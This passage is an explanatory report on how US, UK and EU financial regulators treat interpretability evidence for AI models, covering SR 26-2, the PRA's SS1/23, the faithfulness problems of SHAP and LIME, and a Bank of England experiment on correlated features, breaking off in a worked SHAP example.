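# What US, UK and EU Regulators Accept as Interpretability Evidence for AI Systems

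## What interpretability evidence is and why regulators ask for it

Interpretability evidence is any finding about how an AI model produces its outputs that is presented to those who must judge the model, including bank examiners, consumer protection agencies, courts and the authorities that oversee the most capable AI systems. They ask for it because a modern model learns its behaviour from data, so an engineer can print every number inside a neural network and still be unable to state the rule by which it accepts one borrower and rejects another. Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all treat this as a problem but differ on what would count as solving it, partly because the people asking for explanations want to know different things.

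Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its past loans. The network takes in an applicant's income, debts, payment history and a few dozen other facts. It passes them through layers of small calculations, using weights set during training, and produces one number, an estimate of how likely the applicant is to default.

The bank's validator, who reviews the model independently of the team that built it, wants to know whether the model's inputs, assumptions and construction make sense for lending. US regulators call this conceptual soundness. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued in April 2026, includes "interpretability measures" among the practical ways to check it.

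The supervisor is a public authority that examines the bank continuously and wants to be able to hold it to account. Someone at the bank has to understand the network's limits well enough to answer for its mistakes. US regulators have begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report in June. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, put overall accountability ahead of having a person in the loop.

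The refused applicant asks something much narrower: why did the bank turn me down, and what would change the answer?

The bank may also use a large language model to read payslips or draft refusal letters. The developer of that model answers to an authority that oversees general-purpose models, such as the European Commission's AI Office, though the bank's scoring network would be of no interest to that authority. The authority would want to know whether the language model could be dangerous, for instance by helping an attacker or working around its instructions, and an explanation of a single loan decision would not show that.

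An answer that satisfies one of these people can be useless to another. "Your debts are too high for your income" may be all that the applicant needs, but the validator can't learn from it how the network would score ten thousand applicants in a recession. The 2021 *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by five US financial agencies (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, CFPB and NCUA), distinguishes global explainability, which concerns a model's overall functioning, from local explainability, which concerns one outcome. The agencies also explained that testing a model on past cases is not enough, because managers who don't understand its general operating principles may be unable to judge how it will behave in unforeseen circumstances.

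*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, adds that a bank or insurer may fail to notice an opaque model discriminating unlawfully or underpricing risk. The paper quotes a 2001 warning from the Basel Committee, which sets global bank capital standards, that a black box that bank staff do not understand well "does not provide confidence over the rating process".

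### Three families of evidence

The most direct approach is to use a model simple enough to read. A decision tree sends each applicant down a series of if-then branches to a result. A generalised additive model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a reviewer can inspect the effect of income on its own. Even these models can grow too large for people to follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research that puts the limit at about seven rules or nodes, and a working credit model may need many more.

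When a model is too complex to read, firms usually explain it by studying how its outputs respond to its inputs. Much of this work is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. SHAP does this by averaging the input's marginal contribution over all subsets of inputs. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one case. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision. For example, the bank would have lent if the applicant's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000.

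Outside methods are popular because a firm can apply them to almost any model. Their weakness is faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the ways they fail. An explanation may misstate the real basis of a decision, change drastically after a small change in the input, or hold for one case but not across a wider population. A developer can even build a model so that a misleading explanation of it looks plausible. These failures are harder to manage because there is no accepted standard for a correct explanation. When two methods give different reasons for the same refusal, the validator has no agreed way to tell which is wrong.

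Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal parts of a network that cause a certain behaviour, and test their claims by altering those parts and observing what changes. One technique, the attribution graph, partially traces the intermediate steps a language model takes to turn a prompt into a response. Anthropic researchers applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025.

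A language model can also write out its reasoning, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn against taking this at face value because the written steps do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

### What regulators mean by explainability

The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" have no settled definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for how far someone can explain a model's output to a human (why did it recommend this?) and "interpretability" for how far a human can understand its inner workings (how did it get there?). They acknowledge that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does the reverse, using "explainability" for the "how" and "interpretability" for the "why". They also found that financial regulators have no commonly agreed definition of explainability and instead use several, which reflect each body's own concerns.

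Three of these matter most here. The first is the American wording from the 2021 consultation. The second is British and comes from *SS1/23* (2023), a statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The third comes from the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

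| Source | Meaning of explainability | What a firm could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| United States: OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, CFPB and NCUA | "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs" | Any version that a customer or a company director could follow |
| United Kingdom: Prudential Regulation Authority, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues paraphrase it | The degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms | The technical detail that a validator needs, and the reasons for any single decision |
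| OECD | Plain information, "where feasible and useful", on the data, factors, processes "and/or" logic behind an output, so that those affected can understand it | The logic, if the firm lists the factors; the whole explanation, if the firm judges it not feasible |

These texts leave wide gaps when applied to the loan network. Under the American wording, a bank could hand over the network's weights and the arithmetic that connects them, which fully describe how inputs become outputs but are useful to almost no one. A short plain-language summary could meet the British wording while omitting everything the validator needed. Under the OECD text, the bank could tell the applicant which factors counted without explaining how the network combined them. It could also claim that a useful explanation was not feasible, though that exception does not extend to the separate clause on giving people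 the information to challenge an output that harms them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues omit "where feasible and useful" from their summary of the OECD position, which makes the position sound stricter than it is.

None of the three wordings includes a test of faithfulness, so a firm could offer a clear and plausible account under any of them without having to show that the account is true.

The American wording also has little authority, since the agencies adopted it only for their consultation. One of the five, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also defined explainability in its examiners' handbook, as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand AI processes and outcomes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the agency withdrew the booklet containing that definition in April 2026, and the replacement guidance does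 not define explainability.

### How much legal force stands behind a request

A bank that ignores a request for explanation may face a lawsuit, a difficult meeting or no consequences, depending on the kind of document behind the request. These documents can be roughly ranked by how serious the consequences are.

Statutes carry the most authority, and regulators and courts can enforce them. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a lender to give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal or disclose the right to ask for them. Court rulings come next, because they settle what a statute requires, and later cases start from that reading.

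Supervisory expectations rank below the courts. They are published statements of what a supervisor looks for, not law, and their weight varies considerably. The Prudential Regulation Authority addresses its expectations to banks that have its permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models, and these banks have a reason to comply because they want to keep that permission. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies took the opposite approach in April 2026. Their guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

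A voluntary code applies to the firms that choose to sign it. The main example is the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, whose transparency chapter includes a form for documenting those models. The OECD Recommendation has a similar standing among governments. *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes it as a political commitment that is not binding. Technical standards, written by committees of engineers and industry representatives, have no legal force of their own but can gain some when a law refers to them. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a firm complies if it follows certain European standards.

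In US lending, the refused applicant asks the narrowest question but has the strongest legal backing, a statute. The validator asks about the whole design, relying on guidance that the agencies have said they will not enforce. That guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a separate framework for examiners to cover these systems. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, in line with a presidential order of October. In the framework, the OCC suggests that banks may classify risk by the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy rather than its technical sophistication. The framework's sixteen components include testing, documentation and internal audit, but none has explainability in its title.

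### The case for accepting less explanation

Few financial authorities have written guidelines on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed those of Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, excluding texts that only put the Basel capital standards into local rules. US agencies have since replaced the American documents in the review. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability. In the rest it is implicit, because a board that must understand a model well enough to challenge it, or a validator who must assess its conceptual soundness, needs some explanation of how the model works.

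Firms would struggle to make complex models comply with guidelines that call for explanation. In a deep neural network, thousands of parameters or more interact in non-linear ways, and nobody can conclusively attribute an output to particular combinations of inputs. Models bought from vendors are harder still to explain. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. Japan's supervisor accepts validation of such models based on the best available information, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a vendor's model that the firm does not fully understand as unfit for purpose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that firms must give the riskiest models the most scrutiny and that opacity raises a model's risk rating, so the models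 that are hardest to explain face the strictest demands for explanation.

They propose, in their own names and not on behalf of the Bank for International Settlements, that regulators should openly accept less explainability in exchange for better performance. A developer might first have to justify using a complex model instead of a simpler one. If the complex model fell somewhat short of the explainability standard but performed "unambiguously and significantly better", the regulator could allow it, with safeguards that match the risk of its use. These might include frequent stability tests, output monitoring, human oversight and circuit breakers that automatically halt the model in extreme conditions.

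The paper is more cautious about the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. It suggests that regulators could limit complex models to certain risk categories and exposures, or impose a stricter output floor, which stops the capital figure from a bank's own model falling below a set share of the figure from the regulators' standard formula.

Better performance does not fully make up for weaker explanations, because it is measured in scenarios that the developer thought to test, whereas the US agencies wanted explanations largely for circumstances that nobody had foreseen. Monitoring and circuit breakers limit the damage once a model has begun to fail, but a supervisor cannot use them to learn in advance where it will fail. The output floor is a more convincing safeguard because it limits the harm from a wrong capital figure whether or not anyone understands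 the model, though it does not help a refused applicant. In some cases there may be no trade-off between performance and interpretability. Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute hold that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones, in a 2023 report that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite as an alternative view.

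## United States: the bank model guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued guidance that is the main federal text on how a bank should check its models, although the agencies have said they will not enforce it. Bankers call it SR 26-2, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced SR 11-7, which had guided banks since 2011. The word "interpretability" occurs in the new guidance once, in a sentence about validation, and what a bank should do under that sentence depends heavily on the surrounding text.

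### Which systems count as models

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet total, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. The law firm Orrick compared the old and new texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) and noted that the complexity requirement is new and that methods applying purely mathematical theories no longer count.

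A hypothetical bank with $80 billion in assets wants to use two systems. The first is a credit model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default by adding up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. It is built by gradient boosting, which fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The second is an assistant that runs on a vendor's large language model, summarises applicants' documents for loan officers and drafts letters.

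The credit model fits the definition because it uses a statistical method to produce a number. In a footnote, the agencies confirm that the guidance applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. In the same footnote, they exclude generative and agentic AI, and therefore the assistant, because they consider such AI "novel and rapidly evolving".

This boundary depends on the type of technology, regardless of how the bank uses it. If the bank used the language model instead of the credit model to estimate default risk, the consequences for applicants would be the same, but on a plain reading the guidance would not cover the language model.

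### Validating the credit model

A bank first decides how much checking a model needs. The Federal Reserve and its partners distinguish a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of its assumptions, from its materiality, which depends on its purpose and how much business relies on it. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model and monitor its performance. A credit model that uses hundreds of trees and covers a large loan book should get much more scrutiny, though the bank makes the classification itself.

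Validation then has three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, the validator examines and documents the model's design, construction and developmental testing, including the choice of data. One problem with this model's data is that the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, while the model will also score people the bank would once have refused.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 4%, about 400 should default. If 700 do, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

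A completely opaque model could pass outcomes analysis and monitoring, because both use only the model's results. The agencies mention interpretability under conceptual soundness, the part where a validator has to ask how the model works.

They also expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts throughout the model's life. These reviewers need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get a model changed. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank takes extra care, for example by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

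### The sentence on interpretability measures

The agencies write that a validator may need to evaluate the "theoretical construction" of some models, but that with others it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking".

The distinction makes sense. Some models of corporate default assume that a company fails when its assets are worth less than its debts. A validator can check whether companies really fail that way, and can check each step from the assumption to the formula. Gradient boosting gives the validator much less theory to check. Statistical theory can explain why the training procedure reduces error, but not why an applicant with three credit cards should be riskier than an applicant with two.

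Because the agencies wrote "or" in that sentence, however, a bank can choose benchmarking and produce no interpretability evidence. It might show only that the boosted model ranks borrowers more accurately than its old logistic regression, a simpler model that combines weighted inputs. If both models learned from the same loans, they may share weaknesses that the comparison would not reveal. Elsewhere, the agencies list reliance on common data and assumptions as a source of risk across a bank's models, but they do not apply this point to benchmarking.

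A bank that chooses to use interpretability measures must decide for itself which ones, and the choice can change the result. For example, a simple credit model might add 20 percentage points to an applicant's default risk for a missed payment and ignore its only other input, a record of late fees. If half of past applicants had both a missed payment and a late fee, and the other half had neither, then the predicted risk for an applicant with both is 10 points above average. SHAP, the feature attribution method, divides those 10 points between the two inputs.

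One version of SHAP varies each input separately, even though a late fee cannot occur without a missed payment. It assigns all 10 points to the missed payment, because changing the late fee does not affect the score. Another version follows the pattern in the data, where each input can be inferred from the other, and assigns 5 points to each. The bank could report either result. If the input the model ignores were the applicant's neighbourhood, which can stand in for race, only the second version would assign it points and so raise a question about discrimination.

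The agencies also set no standard for how accurately an explanation must reflect the model. A validator could test this by changing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the score moves as the explanation implies, but the guidance does not mention such a test. The best argument for running one comes from the next sentence of the guidance, in which the agencies call for critical analysis of "both the quality and extent of developmental evidence". An explanation that does not match the model is poor evidence, so a validator could insist on the test, but could also file a SHAP chart without it.

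The guidance also does not require anyone outside the bank to check the result. The agencies say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", so the bank can decide which part of its organization the validators work in.

SR 11-7 tied theory and evidence more closely together than the 2026 guidance does. It asked developers to document support for all their modelling choices, including the theoretical construction, and to compare alternative theories and approaches. It predates today's most common explanation methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), but it went into far more detail about how validators should work, as Orrick's comparison shows.

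| Subject | SR 11-7, as Orrick describes it | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on "incentives, competence, and influence" | Depends on expertise, independence and standing |
| Validators' independence | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers | "Sufficient independence", with no prescribed structure |
| Benchmarking | Specific procedures | An option, with no procedure |
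| Checks on computer code | Detailed discussion | No detailed discussion |
| Size of bank | Most relevant from $1 billion in assets | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |

The benchmarking row matters most for interpretability. The agencies now offer benchmarking as an alternative to evaluating a model's theory, but they have removed their instructions on how to benchmark.

### Size, enforcement and generative AI

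The $30 billion threshold indicates which banks the guidance is likely to be relevant to, but a smaller bank may still fall within it if it uses many complex models. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have begun to produce their own material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI.

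The limit on enforcement applies even to the largest banks. If an examiner found that the $80 billion bank had never tested whether its SHAP charts were faithful, the examiner could not criticize it merely for departing from SR 26-2. The examiner would have to connect the missing test to a breach of law or an unsafe practice, such as mispricing a large share of the bank's loans, and that connection is easier to show once losses have occurred.

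Regulators have also been narrowing the grounds on which examiners can criticise banks more generally. In March, Regulatory Dispatch (2026) reprinted remarks by the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, on a joint proposal with the OCC to define "unsafe or unsound practices" and "matters requiring attention", the formal notices that tell a bank to fix something. A later OCC release, circulated by Compliance Alliance as *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, refers to a joint final rule and directs examiners towards issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or legal compliance. Under the OCC's revised policy, a large bank may face enforcement for practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee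 urged regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the exclusion of generative AI in a speech published on 1 May (Federal Reserve, 2026). She said supervisors had, over time, applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies may need a different approach. The revised text applies "narrowly to traditional models and basic AI applications". Bowman left open what the different approach should be and which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI.

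### What applies to the assistant

In the footnote that excludes generative AI, the agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for such tools. That was the only model guidance for the bank's assistant until the OCC issued its framework for examiners in November.

The OCC took a different view of what makes a system risky. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting, even though SR 26-2 usually does not count fixed-rule software as a model. An examiner using the OCC's framework would therefore ask what the assistant is allowed to do. If a loan officer checks every summary against the original documents and approves every letter, the risk is fairly low. The risk rises if the assistant sends letters unreviewed, or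 if its reading of a payslip goes straight into the credit model as the applicant's income. In the last case the assistant would also matter under SR 26-2, because the agencies treat input quality as part of a model's inherent risk.

Explainability is one of the factors a bank may weigh when it classifies a use under the framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists it alongside the consequences of a decision, whether the decision is reversible, the system's autonomy and the sensitivity of its data. A bank that cannot explain its assistant might therefore put it in a higher risk tier and add human review or stricter testing, but it would not have to produce an explanation. According to the law firm, the OCC also acknowledges that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law.

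The OCC suggests that some principles of model risk management may be "instructive" for these systems, with adjustments for models that vendors update continuously or that give different answers to the same question. Those features make interpretability evidence hard to keep current. If the vendor replaces the language model in June, a study from May may describe a system the bank no longer uses.

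Vendor models also pose a problem under SR 26-2 because a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology. The agencies acknowledge this but still regard it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and conceptual soundness. In September, the federal agencies asked for comment on broader guidance about outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

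Morrison Foerster stresses that the November framework creates no new expectations for banks. Banks can use it to see what an OCC examiner may ask, but a bank without a good answer has not broken a rule.

### What regulators have done since April

When the OCC announced SR 26-2, it said the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the guidance excludes. The OCC repeated the plan in May in almost the same words, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026. It would be the second in about five years. CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views* shows that the 2021 request covered how financial firms used AI, how they governed it and what difficulties they had with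 it.

Examiners are already asking banks about their use of AI. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve want banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The regulators ask about vendors, client data, human oversight and kill switches, and they rely on existing rules for model risk, outside suppliers and consumer protection. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that by October regulators were also asking whether banks use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

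Most of these questions concern where a bank uses AI and whether the bank can stop it. An examiner could get satisfactory answers to all of them without learning how the credit model or the assistant reaches its outputs.

Lending may get closer attention. Orrick (2026) reports that Vice Chair Bowman said in July that using AI directly in decisions about individual customers' credit raises more substantial legal compliance challenges than other uses, and that lower-risk uses should get a lighter approach. The Federal Reserve is also working on an international text, the Financial Stability Board's report on responsible AI adoption. Bowman (2026) said in *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* that the report should be final later in 2026, as part of the US programme for the G20 group of large economies.

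### Flexibility against pressure

Supporters of the lighter text argue that SR 11-7 had become more rigid than its drafters intended. Banks spent heavily on fixed validation cycles and documentation, and Orrick notes complaints that supervisors applied the guidance too prescriptively, especially to community banks. In 2025 the OCC clarified that it did not require those banks to validate their models every year. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had asked the government for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to model risk and for more training for agency staff to dispel what it called ungrounded concerns about AI.

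*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a contributed article in American Banker, credits SR 26-2 with recognising that leaving good models unused also has drawbacks, whereas SR 11-7 dealt with the danger of bad models. The argument is somewhat persuasive for interpretability too, because a validator who no longer has to write pages of theory about a boosted model could spend the time testing what the model does.

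But the guidance doesn't require the validator to use it that way. Good interpretability evidence takes time to produce and may delay a profitable model. Under SR 11-7, a validator who wanted another month for faithfulness tests could warn colleagues that an examiner might object to weak evidence. That warning is now less persuasive, and the validator may also have lost some of the protection that SR 11-7 gave through separate reporting lines and rules on pay.

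*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, by another American Banker contributor, accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. The article argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge generative AI, and that banks will have to devise their own answers. It adds that the agencies wrote SR 11-7 because, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on complex models that underestimated how far losses would move together under extreme stress, and nobody challenged those models enough.

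That history supports strong, independent challenge of models more than a return to theory. Many of the models that failed in 2008 were based on an explicit theory that was wrong. Testing them against evidence might have exposed the errors, which is also the best reason to want interpretability measures that someone has checked.

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. But Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies that left agentic AI outside their guidance.

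The bank still has some incentive outside the guidance to find out how its credit model reaches decisions, because it must give refused applicants its reasons and needs some method of finding them. It has no similar incentive to find out how the assistant produces a summary, unless an examiner asks.

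## United Kingdom: the PRA's principles and the Bank of England's test of explanation methods

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) said that British banks should give a model a higher complexity rating if it is hard to explain, and that models with higher ratings should get a deeper independent review. Two years later it warned banks that the tools they commonly use to explain their models are likely to mislead them.

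### Which banks and which models

The governing text is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23. It applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It excludes insurers, credit unions and the UK branches of foreign banks. The PRA narrowed the scope after a consultation (*PS6/23*).

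Whether a bank is covered therefore depends on how it calculates its capital requirements, not on which AI it uses. If two lenders bought the same credit model but only one had permission to use internal models to calculate its regulatory capital, the PRA would expect only that lender to follow SS1/23. The other would be "welcome to consider" the principles.

For the banks it covers, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines a model broadly in SS1/23, as any quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into output, even if the output is qualitative. The PRA's summary states that the principles apply "regardless of technology". On a plain reading, a language model that summarises loan applications counts as a model once loan officers rely on its summaries. The US agencies left the same tool out of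 SR 26-2. Fixed-rule software doesn't count as a model in either country, but the PRA asks banks to consider applying parts of SS1/23 to it when it is complex and affects important decisions.

The PRA amended SS1/23 in April 2026. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) shows a change to one paragraph, which now states that the expectations "are not conditions for internal model approval". A bank that receives its first permission to use an internal model has 12 months to comply. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) describes this as a clarification of existing policy, but it makes the threat of losing that permission a weaker reason to comply, because the PRA has now said that a bank can get the permission before it meets the expectations. The remaining pressure comes from ordinary supervision and some personal exposure, since each bank must name a senior manager who answers for its model risk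 framework. Each bank must also update a self-assessment for its board at least once a year.

In the same month, the PRA told banks with the permission to assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23 as well, instead of against an older statement. The PRA called this the removal of a duplicate requirement. Lagan, in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, argues that it closed a gap that had existed since 2023. Neither amendment touched what the PRA says about explanation. (Anyone checking the current wording should use the Bank of England's website, because in August the Prudential Regulation Authority had not yet added the revised version to its online rulebook.)

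### Two definitions and one rating

The PRA defines interpretability as "the ease or difficulty of predicting what a model will do", and equates this with how far people can understand the cause of a decision. Explainability is how far they can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms.

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A logistic regression with forty transformed inputs is highly interpretable because a specialist could work out exactly what it will predict for any applicant, but there might be no plain explanation of it that a company director would understand.

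The first definition also combines predicting a model's decisions with knowing their causes, two abilities that don't always go together. A loan officer who has seen thousands of decisions may be able to predict that a model will refuse people with two missed payments, but not know whether it reacts to the missed payments or to something that usually accompanies them. Conversely, SHAP offers causes for a decision the model has already made, but a chart of those causes may be little help in predicting the next one.

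The PRA expects a bank to rate every model for complexity and for materiality, meaning the amount of money, the number of customers and the importance of the decisions that depend on it. The complexity rating should account for data quality, the choice of method, how the bank has implemented the model and how heavily the bank uses it. "Where necessary", and particularly for new technologies, the bank "may also consider" measures of interpretability and explainability in this rating.

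A bank would be unwise to read "may" as permission to ignore them, since the PRA says elsewhere in SS1/23 that it would expect higher model risk where a model is hard to explain in non-technical terms or its output is hard to anticipate. In slides for an October 2025 meeting with banks, the PRA went further and called the two properties "key factors" in a model's complexity.

The two ratings place a model in a tier, which determines the nature and extent of its independent review and how often the bank monitors and revalidates it. SS1/23 doesn't fix the number of tiers. Suppose a bank has three, and gives top-tier models a full review every year and middle-tier models a shorter one every two years. A credit model built from several hundred decision trees might fall on the boundary between these two tiers. If the bank judges the model hard to explain, it goes into the top tier, and an independent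 team reviews it every year instead of every two.

That team has to examine the inputs, calculations and reports, assess conceptual soundness, analyse the developers' evidence critically and run further tests where needed. An American bank can use benchmarking in place of an assessment of the model's theory, but the PRA expects a review of conceptual soundness and, where possible, a comparison with other approaches too. Validators must also have separate reporting lines from developers, which the US agencies no longer spell out. The developers' documents should be detailed enough for an outside expert to understand how the model operates and reproduce its results. For a vendor's model, the bank must satisfy itself that someone has validated it to the bank's own standards. (A subsidiary may rely on its parent group's validation, on certain conditions.)

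The PRA sets no minimum level of explainability, so a bank may use an opaque model if it accepts the extra checking. This is sensible because nobody can measure explainability well, but a bank's main evidence that a complex model is explainable will often be a SHAP chart, which can be wrong. If the people who rate the model accept a wrong chart, they will give the model a lower complexity rating, which leads to a lighter review and makes the bank less likely to discover the error. The PRA expects validators to reassess each model's rating independently, which could prevent this if they know how SHAP can fail.

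### What the PRA told 21 firms

The PRA held two sessions for chief risk officers on 20 and 22 October, with 21 firms taking part. The slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), report that supervisors had seen cases in which a firm's policy contradicted its own list of models. For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity, while the list rated AI models as low.

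The PRA then said that banks now commonly explain their models with SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots (which show how a model's average prediction changes as one input varies). These techniques assume that a model's inputs are independent, or at least uncorrelated, but in real data they rarely are. The slide's key message was that using the techniques on an AI model is "likely to mislead" about which features matter, and so about how the model behaves.

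That is a strong statement for a supervisor to make about an industry's standard tools. The chief risk officers could not yet check it, because the slides credited research that two staff members did not publish until June 2026, eight months later.

The PRA said that simpler techniques may be more appropriate where AI brings only a small gain in performance. It also thought that checking a model every six months may not be often enough if the model recalibrates itself, and suggested that banks prepare fallback models and, in extreme cases, kill switches. It did not suggest a better way to find out which inputs matter. Banks should therefore consider explainability when they rate a model, even though their usual means of judging it may mislead them. The PRA closed the sessions by asking what further guidance firms needed. It has amended SS1/23 once since then, and the amendment does not deal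 with explanation.

### The experiment

The research appears in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Cickovic and Serafino on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. Both work in the Bank's Model Review and Development Division. The blog carries a notice that posts give their authors' views, not necessarily those of the Bank or its committees, so the post has no official standing. The PRA had nonetheless presented the post's conclusion to banks as "our research", on slides under its own name.

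Cickovic and Serafino created two large synthetic datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, but a smaller number were stronger. They consider this pattern typical of credit and economic data. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. Because they had chosen the weights, they knew which features mattered and in what order.

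They fitted four kinds of model to each dataset: linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), gradient boosting and a neural network. They then applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance to each model. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much accuracy the model loses. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

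Their measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation. With *n* features, and with *d* as the difference between a feature's true rank and the rank a method gives it, the measure is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means exactly reversed order. If the true order of five features is A, B, C, D, E, a method that returns B, A, C, E, D swaps only neighbours and scores 0.8. A method that returns C, B, D, A, E puts the most important feature, A, in fourth place and scores 0.3.

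When features were independent, every method ranked them in almost exactly the true order of importance, and results hardly varied between runs. When features were correlated, median agreement with the true order fell to between about 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the method and model. Results also varied widely between runs, and agreement was negative in some. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no true importance moved up.

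The spread should worry a bank as much as the medians, because a bank has one dataset rather than 500 and cannot tell whether its own chart is one of the good ones.

### One applicant, two defensible answers

In the earlier SHAP example, missed payments and late fees always occurred together. Inputs in real credit data usually overlap only partly, and a small calculation shows how SHAP handles such inputs.

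In the example model f = 2·x₁ + 0·x₂, the input x₂ has no effect on the score. Both inputs are standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. An applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 has a score of 2. The average score is 0, so SHAP divides 2 points between the two inputs.

SHAP divides them using the expected scores when the analyst knows neither input, only one, or both. The two versions of the method differ in one of these cases.

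| Known inputs | Expected score, breaking the correlation | Expected score, respecting the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

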